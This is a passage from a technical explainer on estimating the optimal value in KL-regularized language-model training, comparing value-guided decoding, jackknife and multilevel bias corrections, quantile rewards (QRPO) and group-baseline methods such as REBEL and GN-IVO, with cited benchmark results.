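Suppose one token leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and another 30% of the time. At β = 0.1, the exact rule doubles the odds of the better token relative to the reference model, while controlled decoding multiplies them by 20. At β = 0.01, the exact rule still doubles them, but controlled decoding multiplies them by about 10^13. The two methods should therefore have similar accuracy on mathematics but very different KL divergences.

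The experiments of Zhou and colleagues fit this well. They used 1-billion-parameter networks to guide two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Accuracy is for single answers, except in the majority column, which gives the accuracy of the most common result among eight. The MATH results are for MATH500.

| Model and test | Method | Accuracy (%) | Majority of 8 (%) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | Reference | 69.1 | 85.8 | – |
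| | Controlled decoding | 77.8 | 87.2 | 6.39 |
| | Q♯ | 78.4 | 88.1 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | Reference | 82.9 | 90.5 | – |
| | Controlled decoding | 84.5 | 90.9 | 7.43 |
| | Q♯ | 85.1 | 91.4 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | Reference | 25.4 | 34.3 | – |
| | Controlled decoding | 24.9 | 34.3 | 15.27 |
| | Q♯ | 27.1 | 37.9 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | Reference | 43.9 | 57.0 | – |
| | Controlled decoding | 45.3 | 59.0 | 26.8 |
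| | Q♯ | 46.7 | 60.1 | 8.69 |

Q♯ is more accurate than controlled decoding in every comparison, but for single answers the difference is only 0.6 to 2.2 points, and 2.2 points on MATH500 is 11 problems. Q♯'s KL divergence is a third to a half of controlled decoding's. On GSM8K validation questions, controlled decoding's divergence grew quickly as β fell, and its accuracy eventually dropped below the reference model's. Q♯ was much less sensitive to β.

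Even Q♯ moves further from the reference model than it would with exact values. For 0/1 rewards at β = 0.1, the tilted policy's divergence on a prompt is at most about 6.7 · (1 − p), so its average over prompts is at most about 6.7 times the reference model's error rate. For Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, this limit is 1.1, but the reported divergence is 3.67. The other three Q♯ results also exceed their limits. Errors in the learned pass rates are a likely cause, because small errors at each token add up over a long answer. The sampling settings, a temperature of 0.8 with the least likely tokens removed, may also contribute.

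Small networks can guide much larger models. On MATH500, a one-billion-parameter network raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a three-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. The gains for Llama 3 70B were only about one point, and its majority-vote accuracy fell slightly.

In another experiment, the task was to find a path through a star-shaped graph. A model pretrained on correct paths learned to pick the first step at random. Further training with REINFORCE and a variant of direct preference optimization did not fix this, but Q♯ and controlled decoding both reached nearly perfect accuracy. The experiment supports guidance by values in general, though it does not show that the log-mean-exp value is better than the mean.

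### Distributional loss against squared loss

Zhou and colleagues tested their design choices on questions held out from the two training sets. The table shows single-answer accuracy for Llama 3 on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 on MATH.

| Training variant | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, one round | 81.4 | 65.4 |
| Distributional loss, one round | 82.3 | 67.4 |
| Distributional loss, one round, only one prefix per answer | 80.5 | 64.5 |
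| Distributional loss, two rounds | 83.5 | 68.5 |

The distributional loss improves accuracy over the squared loss by 0.9 and 2.0 points on the two datasets. Labeling every later prefix instead of only the first improves accuracy by more, and the second round of data adds about one point. Each dataset has roughly 750 questions, so a single accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The gains are in the same direction on both datasets, but their sizes are uncertain.

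Cross-entropy should help because the value is most sensitive to errors in small pass rates, where the logarithm is steepest. At β = 0.1, predicting a pass rate of 0.01 when the truth is 0.05 lowers the value by 0.16, while predicting 0.51 when the truth is 0.55 lowers it by less than 0.01. Squared loss penalizes these two errors equally, but cross-entropy penalizes the first about 13 times as much as the second.

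### What the regret bound depends on

Zhou and colleagues also prove a bound for a version of Q♯ that tries a random token before the reference model takes over. It limits the total shortfall of the guided policies from V* over K rounds of training. Apart from constants, the bound is

A · V_max · (√(C · b) + E · b).

Here A is the number of possible tokens and V_max is the highest possible reward. The term b is the total amount by which the network's predictions are worse than the true reward distribution, plus log(1/δ). The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true distribution.

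C is the sum, over all rounds and positions, of the relative variance CV² of exp(r/β) among completions of a prefix. If the rewards of these completions vary, C grows in proportion to K and the average shortfall per round falls as 1/√K, as long as b grows slowly. If all completions of each prefix earn the same reward, C is zero and the average shortfall falls almost as fast as 1/K.

E, the envelope term, is the largest value of exp((V_max − V*(sa))/β) over the prefixes and tokens that the reference model can produce. In the tree, this exponential is about 20 for the right branch and about 8,100 for the left, even though the left branch has no randomness. It is larger for the left because a low-value branch's estimated value rises sharply if the network overestimates the chance of a high reward. If the network gives the left branch a 1% chance of earning 1, the branch's estimated value rises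 from 0.10 to 0.54.

For 0/1 rewards, Zhou and colleagues replace the squared coefficient of variation with (1 − p)/p and the envelope with 1/p. They conclude that the bound no longer depends on β if the reference model has a sufficient chance of solving the problem. But p is the pass rate from each reachable prefix, including finished wrong answers, for which p is zero and 1/p is infinite. The general bound remains finite in that case, but its envelope is exp(1/β), about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The theorem therefore does not show that Q♯ can use an arbitrarily small β without weakening the guarantee. The factor A, which is over 100,000 for Llama 3, also makes the bound far too loose to predict how much data a real model needs.

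### Searching in blocks

Guiding every token requires running the value network at every step. Mudgal and colleagues also proposed a coarser method, in which the reference model writes K candidate blocks and the highest-scoring one becomes the next part of the answer. This method achieved the same reward as choosing among complete answers, with up to ten times fewer candidates. It no longer samples from the tilted policy, and only the ranking of the blocks matters.

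*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies block search to long mathematical reasoning. Its 1.5-billion-parameter network predicts whether a completion will be correct, incorrect or unfinished. The score of a prefix is the predicted probability of a correct answer, so the method estimates only the mean reward. With 0/1 rewards, the log-mean-exp value would rank the blocks identically, so a search that keeps the best blocks would keep the same ones under either score.

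For each of about 50,000 problems, 14 solutions from DeepSeek models of four sizes were each cut at four random points, and the smallest model finished the answer from each point. Removing the problems on which all 56 completions failed left about 45,000 problems and 2.5 million labeled completions. During the search, the model writes two candidate blocks of 4,096 tokens for each partial answer, and the search keeps the highest-scoring half of all the blocks. At the end, the search adds up the scores of the finished answers that reach each result and picks the result with the highest total.

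The test was 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT. With a budget of 256 answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 45.7% using guided search and a weighted vote, compared with 39.7% using a simple majority vote. (The paper's abstract gives a budget of 64 for this result, but its results table gives 256.) Weighted voting without search reached 43.2%, so more than half of the gain came from the final vote. Choosing blocks at random while keeping the weighted vote did worse than guided search, which confirms that the intermediate scores help.

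The same network also guided larger models. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 50.5% with majority voting to 56.4%, but a 14-billion-parameter model's only from 59.6% to 61.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the largest model's reasoning differs too much from the training data. The network's estimates also don't match the large model's abilities, since a prefix that the small model has almost no chance of finishing correctly may be easy for the large one.

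A network can also learn the mean reward of a policy other than the reference model. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a network with squared loss, uses it to guide generation, and retrains it on the rewards of the guided answers. The experiments cover summarization, dialogue and instruction following, but not mathematical reasoning. The guided policy finishes these answers, whereas the reference model always does so in Q♯, so the network learns the guided policy's mean reward. Even if that policy were optimal, its mean reward would exceed V* by β times the KL divergence from the reference model over the rest of the answer. In the right branch of the tree at β = 0.1, the mean reward is 0.05 under the reference model and 0.999 under the tilted policy, while the optimal value is 0.70.

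Wang and colleagues tried block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens, and 4,096 worked best at every budget they tested, even though smaller blocks allow more frequent corrections. They suggest that an imperfect network's errors accumulate when it intervenes too often. Mudgal and colleagues show that keeping the better of two blocks adds at most 0.19 to the KL divergence, so the limit grows with the number of blocks. For an answer of 11,000 tokens, the limit is about 0.6 with three blocks of 4,096 tokens and about 130 with almost 700 blocks of 16 tokens.

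## Correcting the estimate or doing without it

A developer who has sampled and scored N reference answers can remove part of the Jensen bias without sampling more. The standard tool is the jackknife, which estimates the bias from how much V̂ changes when it is computed from one fewer answer.

### The jackknife

Leave out one answer, compute the log-mean-exp estimate from the other N − 1, and repeat this for every answer. Let V̄ be the average of these N leave-one-out estimates. The jackknife estimate is

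V̂_J = N · V̂ − (N − 1) · V̄.

It removes the 1/N term of the bias:

1. For large N, the average of V̂ is V* − a/N − b/N², where a = β · CV²/2 and b doesn't depend on N.
2. Each leave-one-out estimate is an ordinary estimate from N − 1 answers, so the average of V̄ is V* − a/(N − 1) − b/(N − 1)².
3. Multiplying the first average by N gives N · V* − a − b/N. Multiplying the second by N − 1 gives (N − 1) · V* − a − b/(N − 1).
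4. Subtracting leaves V* + b/(N(N − 1)), so the remaining bias is of order 1/N².

*A Few Equivalent Perspectives on Jackknife Bias Correction* (2022) derives the same cancellation for any statistic whose bias has a 1/N term. Nowozin applied it to the logarithm of an average in hidden-variable models and extended it to leave out up to m answers at a time, which reduces the bias to order 1/N^(m+1).

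The jackknife correction never lowers the estimate. It adds (N − 1) · (V̂ − V̄) to V̂, and V̂ is never below V̄, by the same Jensen argument that proves the bias shrinks with N. As *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) points out, the jackknife reduces bias but increases variance, and its average is no longer guaranteed to stay below the true value.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the calculation needs only the number of correct answers. If one of eight answers is correct and β = 0.5, V̂ is 0.294. Leaving out the correct answer gives 0, and leaving out a wrong one gives 0.324, so the average V̄ over all eight is 0.284 and V̂_J is 0.362. The table averages over all possible samples of eight from the earlier prompt with a pass rate of 0.1.

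| β | V* | Bias of V̂ | Bias of V̂_J | Standard deviation of V̂ | Standard deviation of V̂_J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.197 | 0.222 |
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 0.304 | 0.065 | 0.406 | 0.638 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.429 | 0.095 | 0.494 | 0.843 |

At β = 0.5 the jackknife removes 86% of the bias, but it does not change the estimates from the samples that cause it. When all eight answers are wrong, V̂ and every leave-one-out estimate are 0, so V̂_J is also 0. The jackknife lowers the average bias by raising the other estimates, which were already too high on this prompt. Even one correct answer in eight gives an estimated pass rate of 0.125, above the true 0.1. The correction therefore moves no estimate closer to V*, and the root-mean-square error rises from 0.201 to 0.222.

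At small β the estimates stop making sense individually. With β = 0.001 and one correct answer in eight, V̂_J is 1.87, although no answer earns more than 1. The 1/N law doesn't hold here, because the bias is close to (1 − p)^N. Inserting this into the jackknife formula gives a remaining bias of about

(1 − p)^(N−1) · (1 − Np).

With eight answers and a pass rate of 0.01, the correction only reduces the bias of V̂ from 0.92 to 0.86. At a pass rate of 0.3, it changes the bias from 0.058 to −0.115, an overestimate twice the size of the original bias.

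The jackknife is most useful for averages over many prompts at moderate β, such as an estimate of how much reward training could gain on a whole dataset, because averaging reduces the noise it adds but would not reduce the bias it corrects. For on-policy training it is probably counterproductive, because an error in V̂ that is independent of the training answers adds noise to the updates but does not bias them.

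Sampling extra answers can reduce the noise in the jackknife estimate. *U-Statistics for Importance-Weighted Variational Inference* (2023) allows more samples to be drawn than the sample size used in the formula. In one of its experiments with 24 samples, the jackknife combines the average estimate over all subsets of eight with the average over all subsets of seven. The result has the same bias as a jackknife on eight samples but less variance. There are 735,471 ways to choose eight answers from 24, but with right-or-wrong rewards the average over subsets reduces to a short sum over the possible numbers of correct answers in a subset. On a hard prompt, the main benefit would still come from the larger sample itself, because at a pass rate of 0.1 the chance of drawing no correct answers is 8% with 24 answers, compared with 43% with eight.

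### Unbiased estimates from a random number of answers

It is possible to remove the bias completely by letting chance decide how many answers to sample. Write V̂_k for the estimate from the first k answers. Its average climbs from the mean reward at k = 1 to V* as k grows, so V* equals the average of V̂_1 plus the averages of all the later steps V̂_(k+1) − V̂_k. Nobody can compute infinitely many steps, but a developer can draw a random stopping point K and use

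V̂_1 + Σ_(k=1 to K) (V̂_(k+1) − V̂_k) / P(K ≥ k).

The sum includes step k with probability P(K ≥ k), so dividing the step by that probability restores its full weight on average. This technique is called Russian roulette and dates from 1950s work on particle physics. *SUMO* (Luo, Beatson and colleagues, 2020) used it to estimate log-probabilities in hidden-variable models.

The distribution of K is hard to choose. The mean square of step k falls as 1/k². If P(K ≥ k) falls as k^(−c), the variance is finite only when c is below 1 and the average number of answers is finite only when c is above 1, so no c satisfies both conditions. Luo and colleagues set P(K ≥ k) to 1/k up to k = 80 and then reduce it by 10% per step. This takes about five steps on average, but there is no proof that the variance is finite. In their experiments, the steps shrank faster than the bound, and models trained with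 the estimator beat those trained with the ordinary one with the same average amount of computation. Some gradients were very large and had to be clipped when training one of the two networks, which biases that network's updates.

Multilevel Monte Carlo avoids the conflict when rewards are bounded. It doubles the sample at each level and takes the difference between V̂ on all 2m answers and the average of V̂ on the two halves. The leading errors cancel, so the mean square of this difference falls as 1/m², even though each level doubles the sample rather than adding a single answer. If a developer picks m from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on with probability proportional to m^(−1.5), both the variance and the average number of answers are finite.

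The estimate's variance is finite but can still be large. For the prompt with a pass rate of 0.1, this scheme uses 5.4 answers on average, including one separate answer for V̂_1. The estimate's standard deviation is about 0.5 at β = 0.5 and 4.2 at β = 0.001, although the quantity being estimated is between 0 and 1. Most runs use few answers and return an estimate that is too low, while occasional long runs return very large corrections. Removing the bias this way makes sense when averaging over a large dataset, but not when training will store and reuse a single estimate.

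### Making the partition function known in advance

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, replaces each reward with its rank among reference answers, so that nobody has to estimate Z at all. The quantile reward of an answer is the probability that a reference answer to the same prompt scores no higher:

R_q(x,y) = P(r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y)), with y′ drawn from π_ref.

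An answer better than 90% of reference answers gets 0.9, whatever its original score. If the original rewards vary continuously, the quantile rewards of reference answers are uniform between 0 and 1:

1. The quantile reward is at most u exactly when the original reward is at or below the u-th quantile of the reference rewards.
2. By definition, a reference answer falls at or below that quantile with probability u.
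3. A quantity that is at most u with probability u, for every u between 0 and 1, has a uniform distribution.

The partition function is then an integral with a simple answer:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β · (exp(1/β) − 1).

The optimal value is the same for every prompt and reference model. At practical values of β the −1 is negligible, so the optimal value is about 1 + β log β. QRPO trains the policy with the same squared loss as A*-PO, using R_q as the reward and this constant in place of V̂. At β = 0.1 the constant is 0.77, so training should raise the probability of reference answers in the top 23% and lower the rest. At β = 0.001, it should raise the probability of only the top 0.7%.

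### Where the sampling error goes

QRPO must estimate the quantile from samples, so it scores n reference answers and takes the share that score no higher than the training answer. This share is an unbiased estimate of the true quantile q, with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). For an answer at the 90th percentile, the standard deviation is 0.30 with one reference answer, 0.17 with three and 0.07 with 20. QRPO does not take the logarithm of this share, so the estimate has no Jensen bias.

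This is the main advantage over estimating Z directly. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards, σ = 1 and β = 0.1, V̂ computed from eight answers was too low by about 3.8 on average.

An error in V̂ shifts the training targets of all answers to a prompt equally, whereas an error in the quantile can differ between answers, so it can't be treated as a constant baseline. With a single reference answer, every training answer gets a quantile reward of 0 or 1, so an answer slightly better than the reference gets the same reward as a much better one.

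Matrenok and colleagues suggest saving computation by reusing the reference answers as training answers, but this can bias the quantile estimates. If an answer counts itself among the n reference answers, its estimated quantile is higher than its true quantile q by (1 − q)/n on average. A developer can avoid this by leaving each answer out of its own comparison set.

### Results with one to twenty reference rewards

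The experiments on the number of reference rewards used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the reward model ArmoRM scored its answers to general chat prompts. When the training answers came from the starting model itself, the reward after training rose steadily with the number of reference rewards. When they came from a stronger model, one to three reference rewards were almost enough. Matrenok and colleagues explain that the stronger model's answers mostly score above nearly all reference answers, so their quantiles are close to 1 and a few comparisons are enough to establish this.

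The better source of training answers depended on β. At β = 0.1, the starting model's answers did better than the stronger model's with at least a moderate number of reference rewards. At β = 0.003, the stronger model's answers gave the best results overall, and the starting model's answers came close only with many reference rewards.

The main comparison is between QRPO and three methods that learn from pairs of answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from which of two answers is better, SimPO does the same but corrects for length and uses no reference model, and REBEL learns from the difference in reward. The researchers trained 225 models per method across a range of settings and selected the best on held-out data. For chat, the table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each answer with a fixed competitor's. QRPO used one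 reference reward per prompt on the Magpie-Air dataset and three on UltraFeedback.

| Model and training data | Start (%) | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) | REBEL (%) | QRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

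QRPO is first or tied for first in every row, although its lead over SimPO is small in three. The reward model's own length-adjusted scores give the same result for Llama, but for Mistral they put DPO or SimPO ahead by margins within the variation between runs. On LeetCode programming problems, with 20 reference rewards per problem, the average share of test cases passed rose from 20.9% to 32.7% with QRPO, 30.2% with DPO and 26.1% with REBEL.

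These results show that a method with an exact Z can compete with methods that cancel it. The comparison doesn't test whether quantile rewards work better than a log-mean-exp estimate, because none of the competing methods uses such an estimate. It also leaves out GRPO and PPO, and all training used fixed datasets.

At the β of 0.0003 that gave the best chat results, the optimal value of the quantile reward is 0.998. With a single reference reward, the target is therefore +0.002 for an answer that matches or beats it and −0.998 for an answer that loses to it. Training consists almost entirely of making losing answers less likely, and it relies on the network to move that probability to good answers. Matrenok and colleagues report that these runs improve quickly at first and later deteriorate sharply, and they advise against such a small β when a model has to stay good at many tasks.

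### A different reward has a different optimum

The exact Z is for the quantile reward, so QRPO's optimal policy is not the tilted policy for the original reward. Matrenok and colleagues show that QRPO's optimal policy approximates best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the best, with N = 1/β + 1 (11 answers at β = 0.1).

Using quantile rewards can change the optimal policy a lot. If rewards are normal with σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the original tilted policy earns ten standard deviations more than the reference on average, while the optimal policy for quantile rewards at the same β earns only about 1.5 more. QRPO needs so few samples partly because its target policy is much closer to the reference. This may be an advantage when the reward model is unreliable far above the scores it was trained on. It is a disadvantage when the size of a reward matters, because quantile rewards depend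 only on rank, so a tiny improvement can count as much as an enormous one.

A further transformation of the quantile can restore the original shape of the reward distribution. For example, applying the inverse of the normal distribution function makes the rewards of reference answers normal again, and Z is exactly exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)) for the chosen mean μ and standard deviation σ. But the upper tail then becomes hard to estimate again, this time in the reward, because an answer that beats all n reference answers has an estimated quantile of 1, where the inverse function is infinite.

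Right-or-wrong rewards cause a more basic problem, because tied answers make the quantiles non-uniform. A correct answer has a quantile reward of 1 and a wrong one has 1 − p, where p is the pass rate, so

Z = p · exp(1/β) + (1 − p) · exp((1 − p)/β).

This approach depends on p, which the developer again has to estimate from samples. Matrenok and colleagues recommend it when a reward has fewer than about ten possible values, but do not say how its noise compares with that of the original estimate. For LeetCode, they avoid the problem by rewarding the share of test cases passed, which they treat as continuous.

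The reward gap between a correct and a wrong answer is now p, the reference model's pass rate, so the incentive to improve is weakest on hard prompts. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy raises a pass rate of 10% to 99.96%, but a pass rate of 1% only to 2.7%. With the original reward, it would solve both prompts almost every time.

### Cancelling the value within a group

Some methods keep the original reward and compare answers to the same prompt, so that V* drops out. For a training answer, let

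d = r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

Under the tilted policy, d equals V* for every answer, so REBEL minimizes the squared difference (d₁ − d₂)² between two answers to the same prompt. This works for any reward and keeps the original optimum, but it can't use a stored dataset with only one answer per prompt.

This idea extends from pairs to larger groups. The sum of squared differences over all pairs in a group of G answers equals G times the sum of squared deviations of d from the group's average. REBEL therefore minimizes the same squared loss as A*-PO, with V̂ replaced by the pair's average d. AGRO, the method of Tang and colleagues whose baseline appeared earlier, uses this average for larger groups. At the start of training all log-ratios are zero, so the average is the group's mean reward. As the policy approaches the optimum, the average rises to V*, so V* doesn't have to be estimated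 separately.

Ritter and colleagues also count Kimi K2, a large model from Moonshot AI, among the methods that use a group baseline instead of V̂. If the baseline is the mean reward without the log-ratios, it stays below V* by the full one-sample bias, which is small only at large β. With old answers, this gap holds the policy back.

Matrenok and colleagues object to relative rewards for another reason. If the log-ratios of both answers in a pair fall by the same amount, REBEL's loss doesn't change, so probability can drift to answers outside the dataset. QRPO gives each answer its own target, so a common shift does change its loss. Yet when QRPO was trained on a dataset of better and worse answers, the probabilities of both still fell at every β from 0.0001 to 0.01. The better answers gained probability only at β = 0.1.

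*Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GN-IVO, which cancels Z by division instead of subtraction. GN-IVO samples K answers from a frozen copy of the policy, which serves as π_ref, and computes each answer's share of the total exp(r/β). It then trains the policy so that the ratios π/π_ref have the same shares. Z scales every ratio by the same factor, so it cancels. GN-IVO also applies this loss to answers cut off at a random point, which gives the policy information about which steps were good.

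The theory weights each answer by exp(r/β), but Choi and colleagues divide the weights by their group total for stability, which brings back a sampling bias for these partial answers. Suppose one partial answer leads to a correct result half the time and another one time in ten. At small β, their shares should be 83% and 17%. In a group of two, the normalized weights average 70% and 30%, because each answer gets 50% when both fail. The bias vanishes as K grows, and it doesn't affect complete answers.

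In mathematics tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GN-IVO ranked first or tied for first in single-answer accuracy on all five problem sets. It beat GRPO by one problem on each of AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. Its advantage was larger in open-ended writing. On helpfulness, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached a reward of 3.37 with GN-IVO and 2.01 with GRPO. A version of GN-IVO that compared only complete answers reached 2.56, so the group loss helped even without partial answers. These scores are the best of three runs for each method.

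### Learning the value with a network

When each prompt has only one stored answer, there is no second answer to compare it with. DRO, a method by Richemond and colleagues (2024), handles this case by training a second network alongside the policy, with the same squared loss, to predict each prompt's value. For a fixed policy, the best prediction is the average d for that prompt, and the network can pool information from similar prompts. The developer has to store and train the extra network, and errors in either model affect the other.

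There is little evidence on how well this works. Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out of their comparison, partly because there was no open implementation. In Choi and colleagues' tests, DRO scored well below GN-IVO, with a reward of 1.32 on the helpfulness task with Llama. But DRO used one answer per prompt while GN-IVO used a group, so the gap reflects the number of answers as well as the method.

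### Soft Policy Optimization still needs an estimate for each prompt

The policy's own probabilities can supply the values of partial answers. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a partial answer as the value of the prompt plus β times the sum of the log-ratios of all tokens so far. These values satisfy the soft Bellman equation for any policy parameters, because next-token probabilities sum to 1. Training only has to make the value after the last token equal the reward, which is the same equation that A*-PO fits. The method needs no value network. It can also use old data, so it trained about 85% faster than PPO on programming problems.

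Cohen and colleagues' method still requires an estimate of V* for each prompt. Before training, they sample 800 reference answers per prompt, 100 times as many as A*-PO uses, count the successes and apply the closed form for two rewards. This sample is ample for a pass rate of 0.01, where the chance that none of the answers is correct is 0.03%, but at 0.001 that chance is still 45%. They mention learning the prompt's value during training as an alternative, but consider it hard to learn values that generalize across prompts.

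They also use a loss that avoids the Jensen bias when the targets for partial answers come from samples. Their rewards are 0 for success and −1 for failure, so exp(r/β) is between 0 and 1 and its average can serve as a probability. The cross-entropy loss is linear in this target, so an unbiased sample average of exp(r/β) gives an unbiased loss. As in Q♯, the logarithm comes only after the network has averaged over many examples.

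### What each option assumes

The choice depends on the kind of reward, β, and whether the developer can sample new answers or has only a fixed dataset.

| Option | Rewards | β | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackknife | No rare answers that dominate Z | Large enough that CV² is well below N | The N reference answers already scored |
| Random truncation or multilevel | Bounded, for the multilevel version | Moderate, because noise grows as β falls | New reference answers, occasionally very many |
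| QRPO | Continuous, and only their ranks matter | Chosen for a 0-to-1 scale | Any training answers, plus at least one reference answer per prompt |
| REBEL, AGRO | Any | Any, with the same β for rewards and log-ratios | Two or more answers per prompt |
| Mean reward alone | Any | Large, unless the answers are new | Several answers per prompt from a recent policy |
| GN-IVO | Any | Not so small that one answer takes all the weight | A group of answers from the reference copy |
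| DRO | Any | Any, with the same β for rewards and log-ratios | One answer per prompt, and prompts similar enough to share a network |
| Soft Policy Optimization | Two values, 0 and −1 in the experiments | Any, if the sample contains a success | Hundreds of reference answers per prompt, then any training answers |

When every available answer to a prompt is wrong, none of these options supplies a correct one. The group methods cannot rank one answer above another, the jackknife returns the uncorrected value, and QRPO's estimated quantiles are all equal. A value network can at best predict from other prompts that a better answer exists, but it cannot give the policy that answer.
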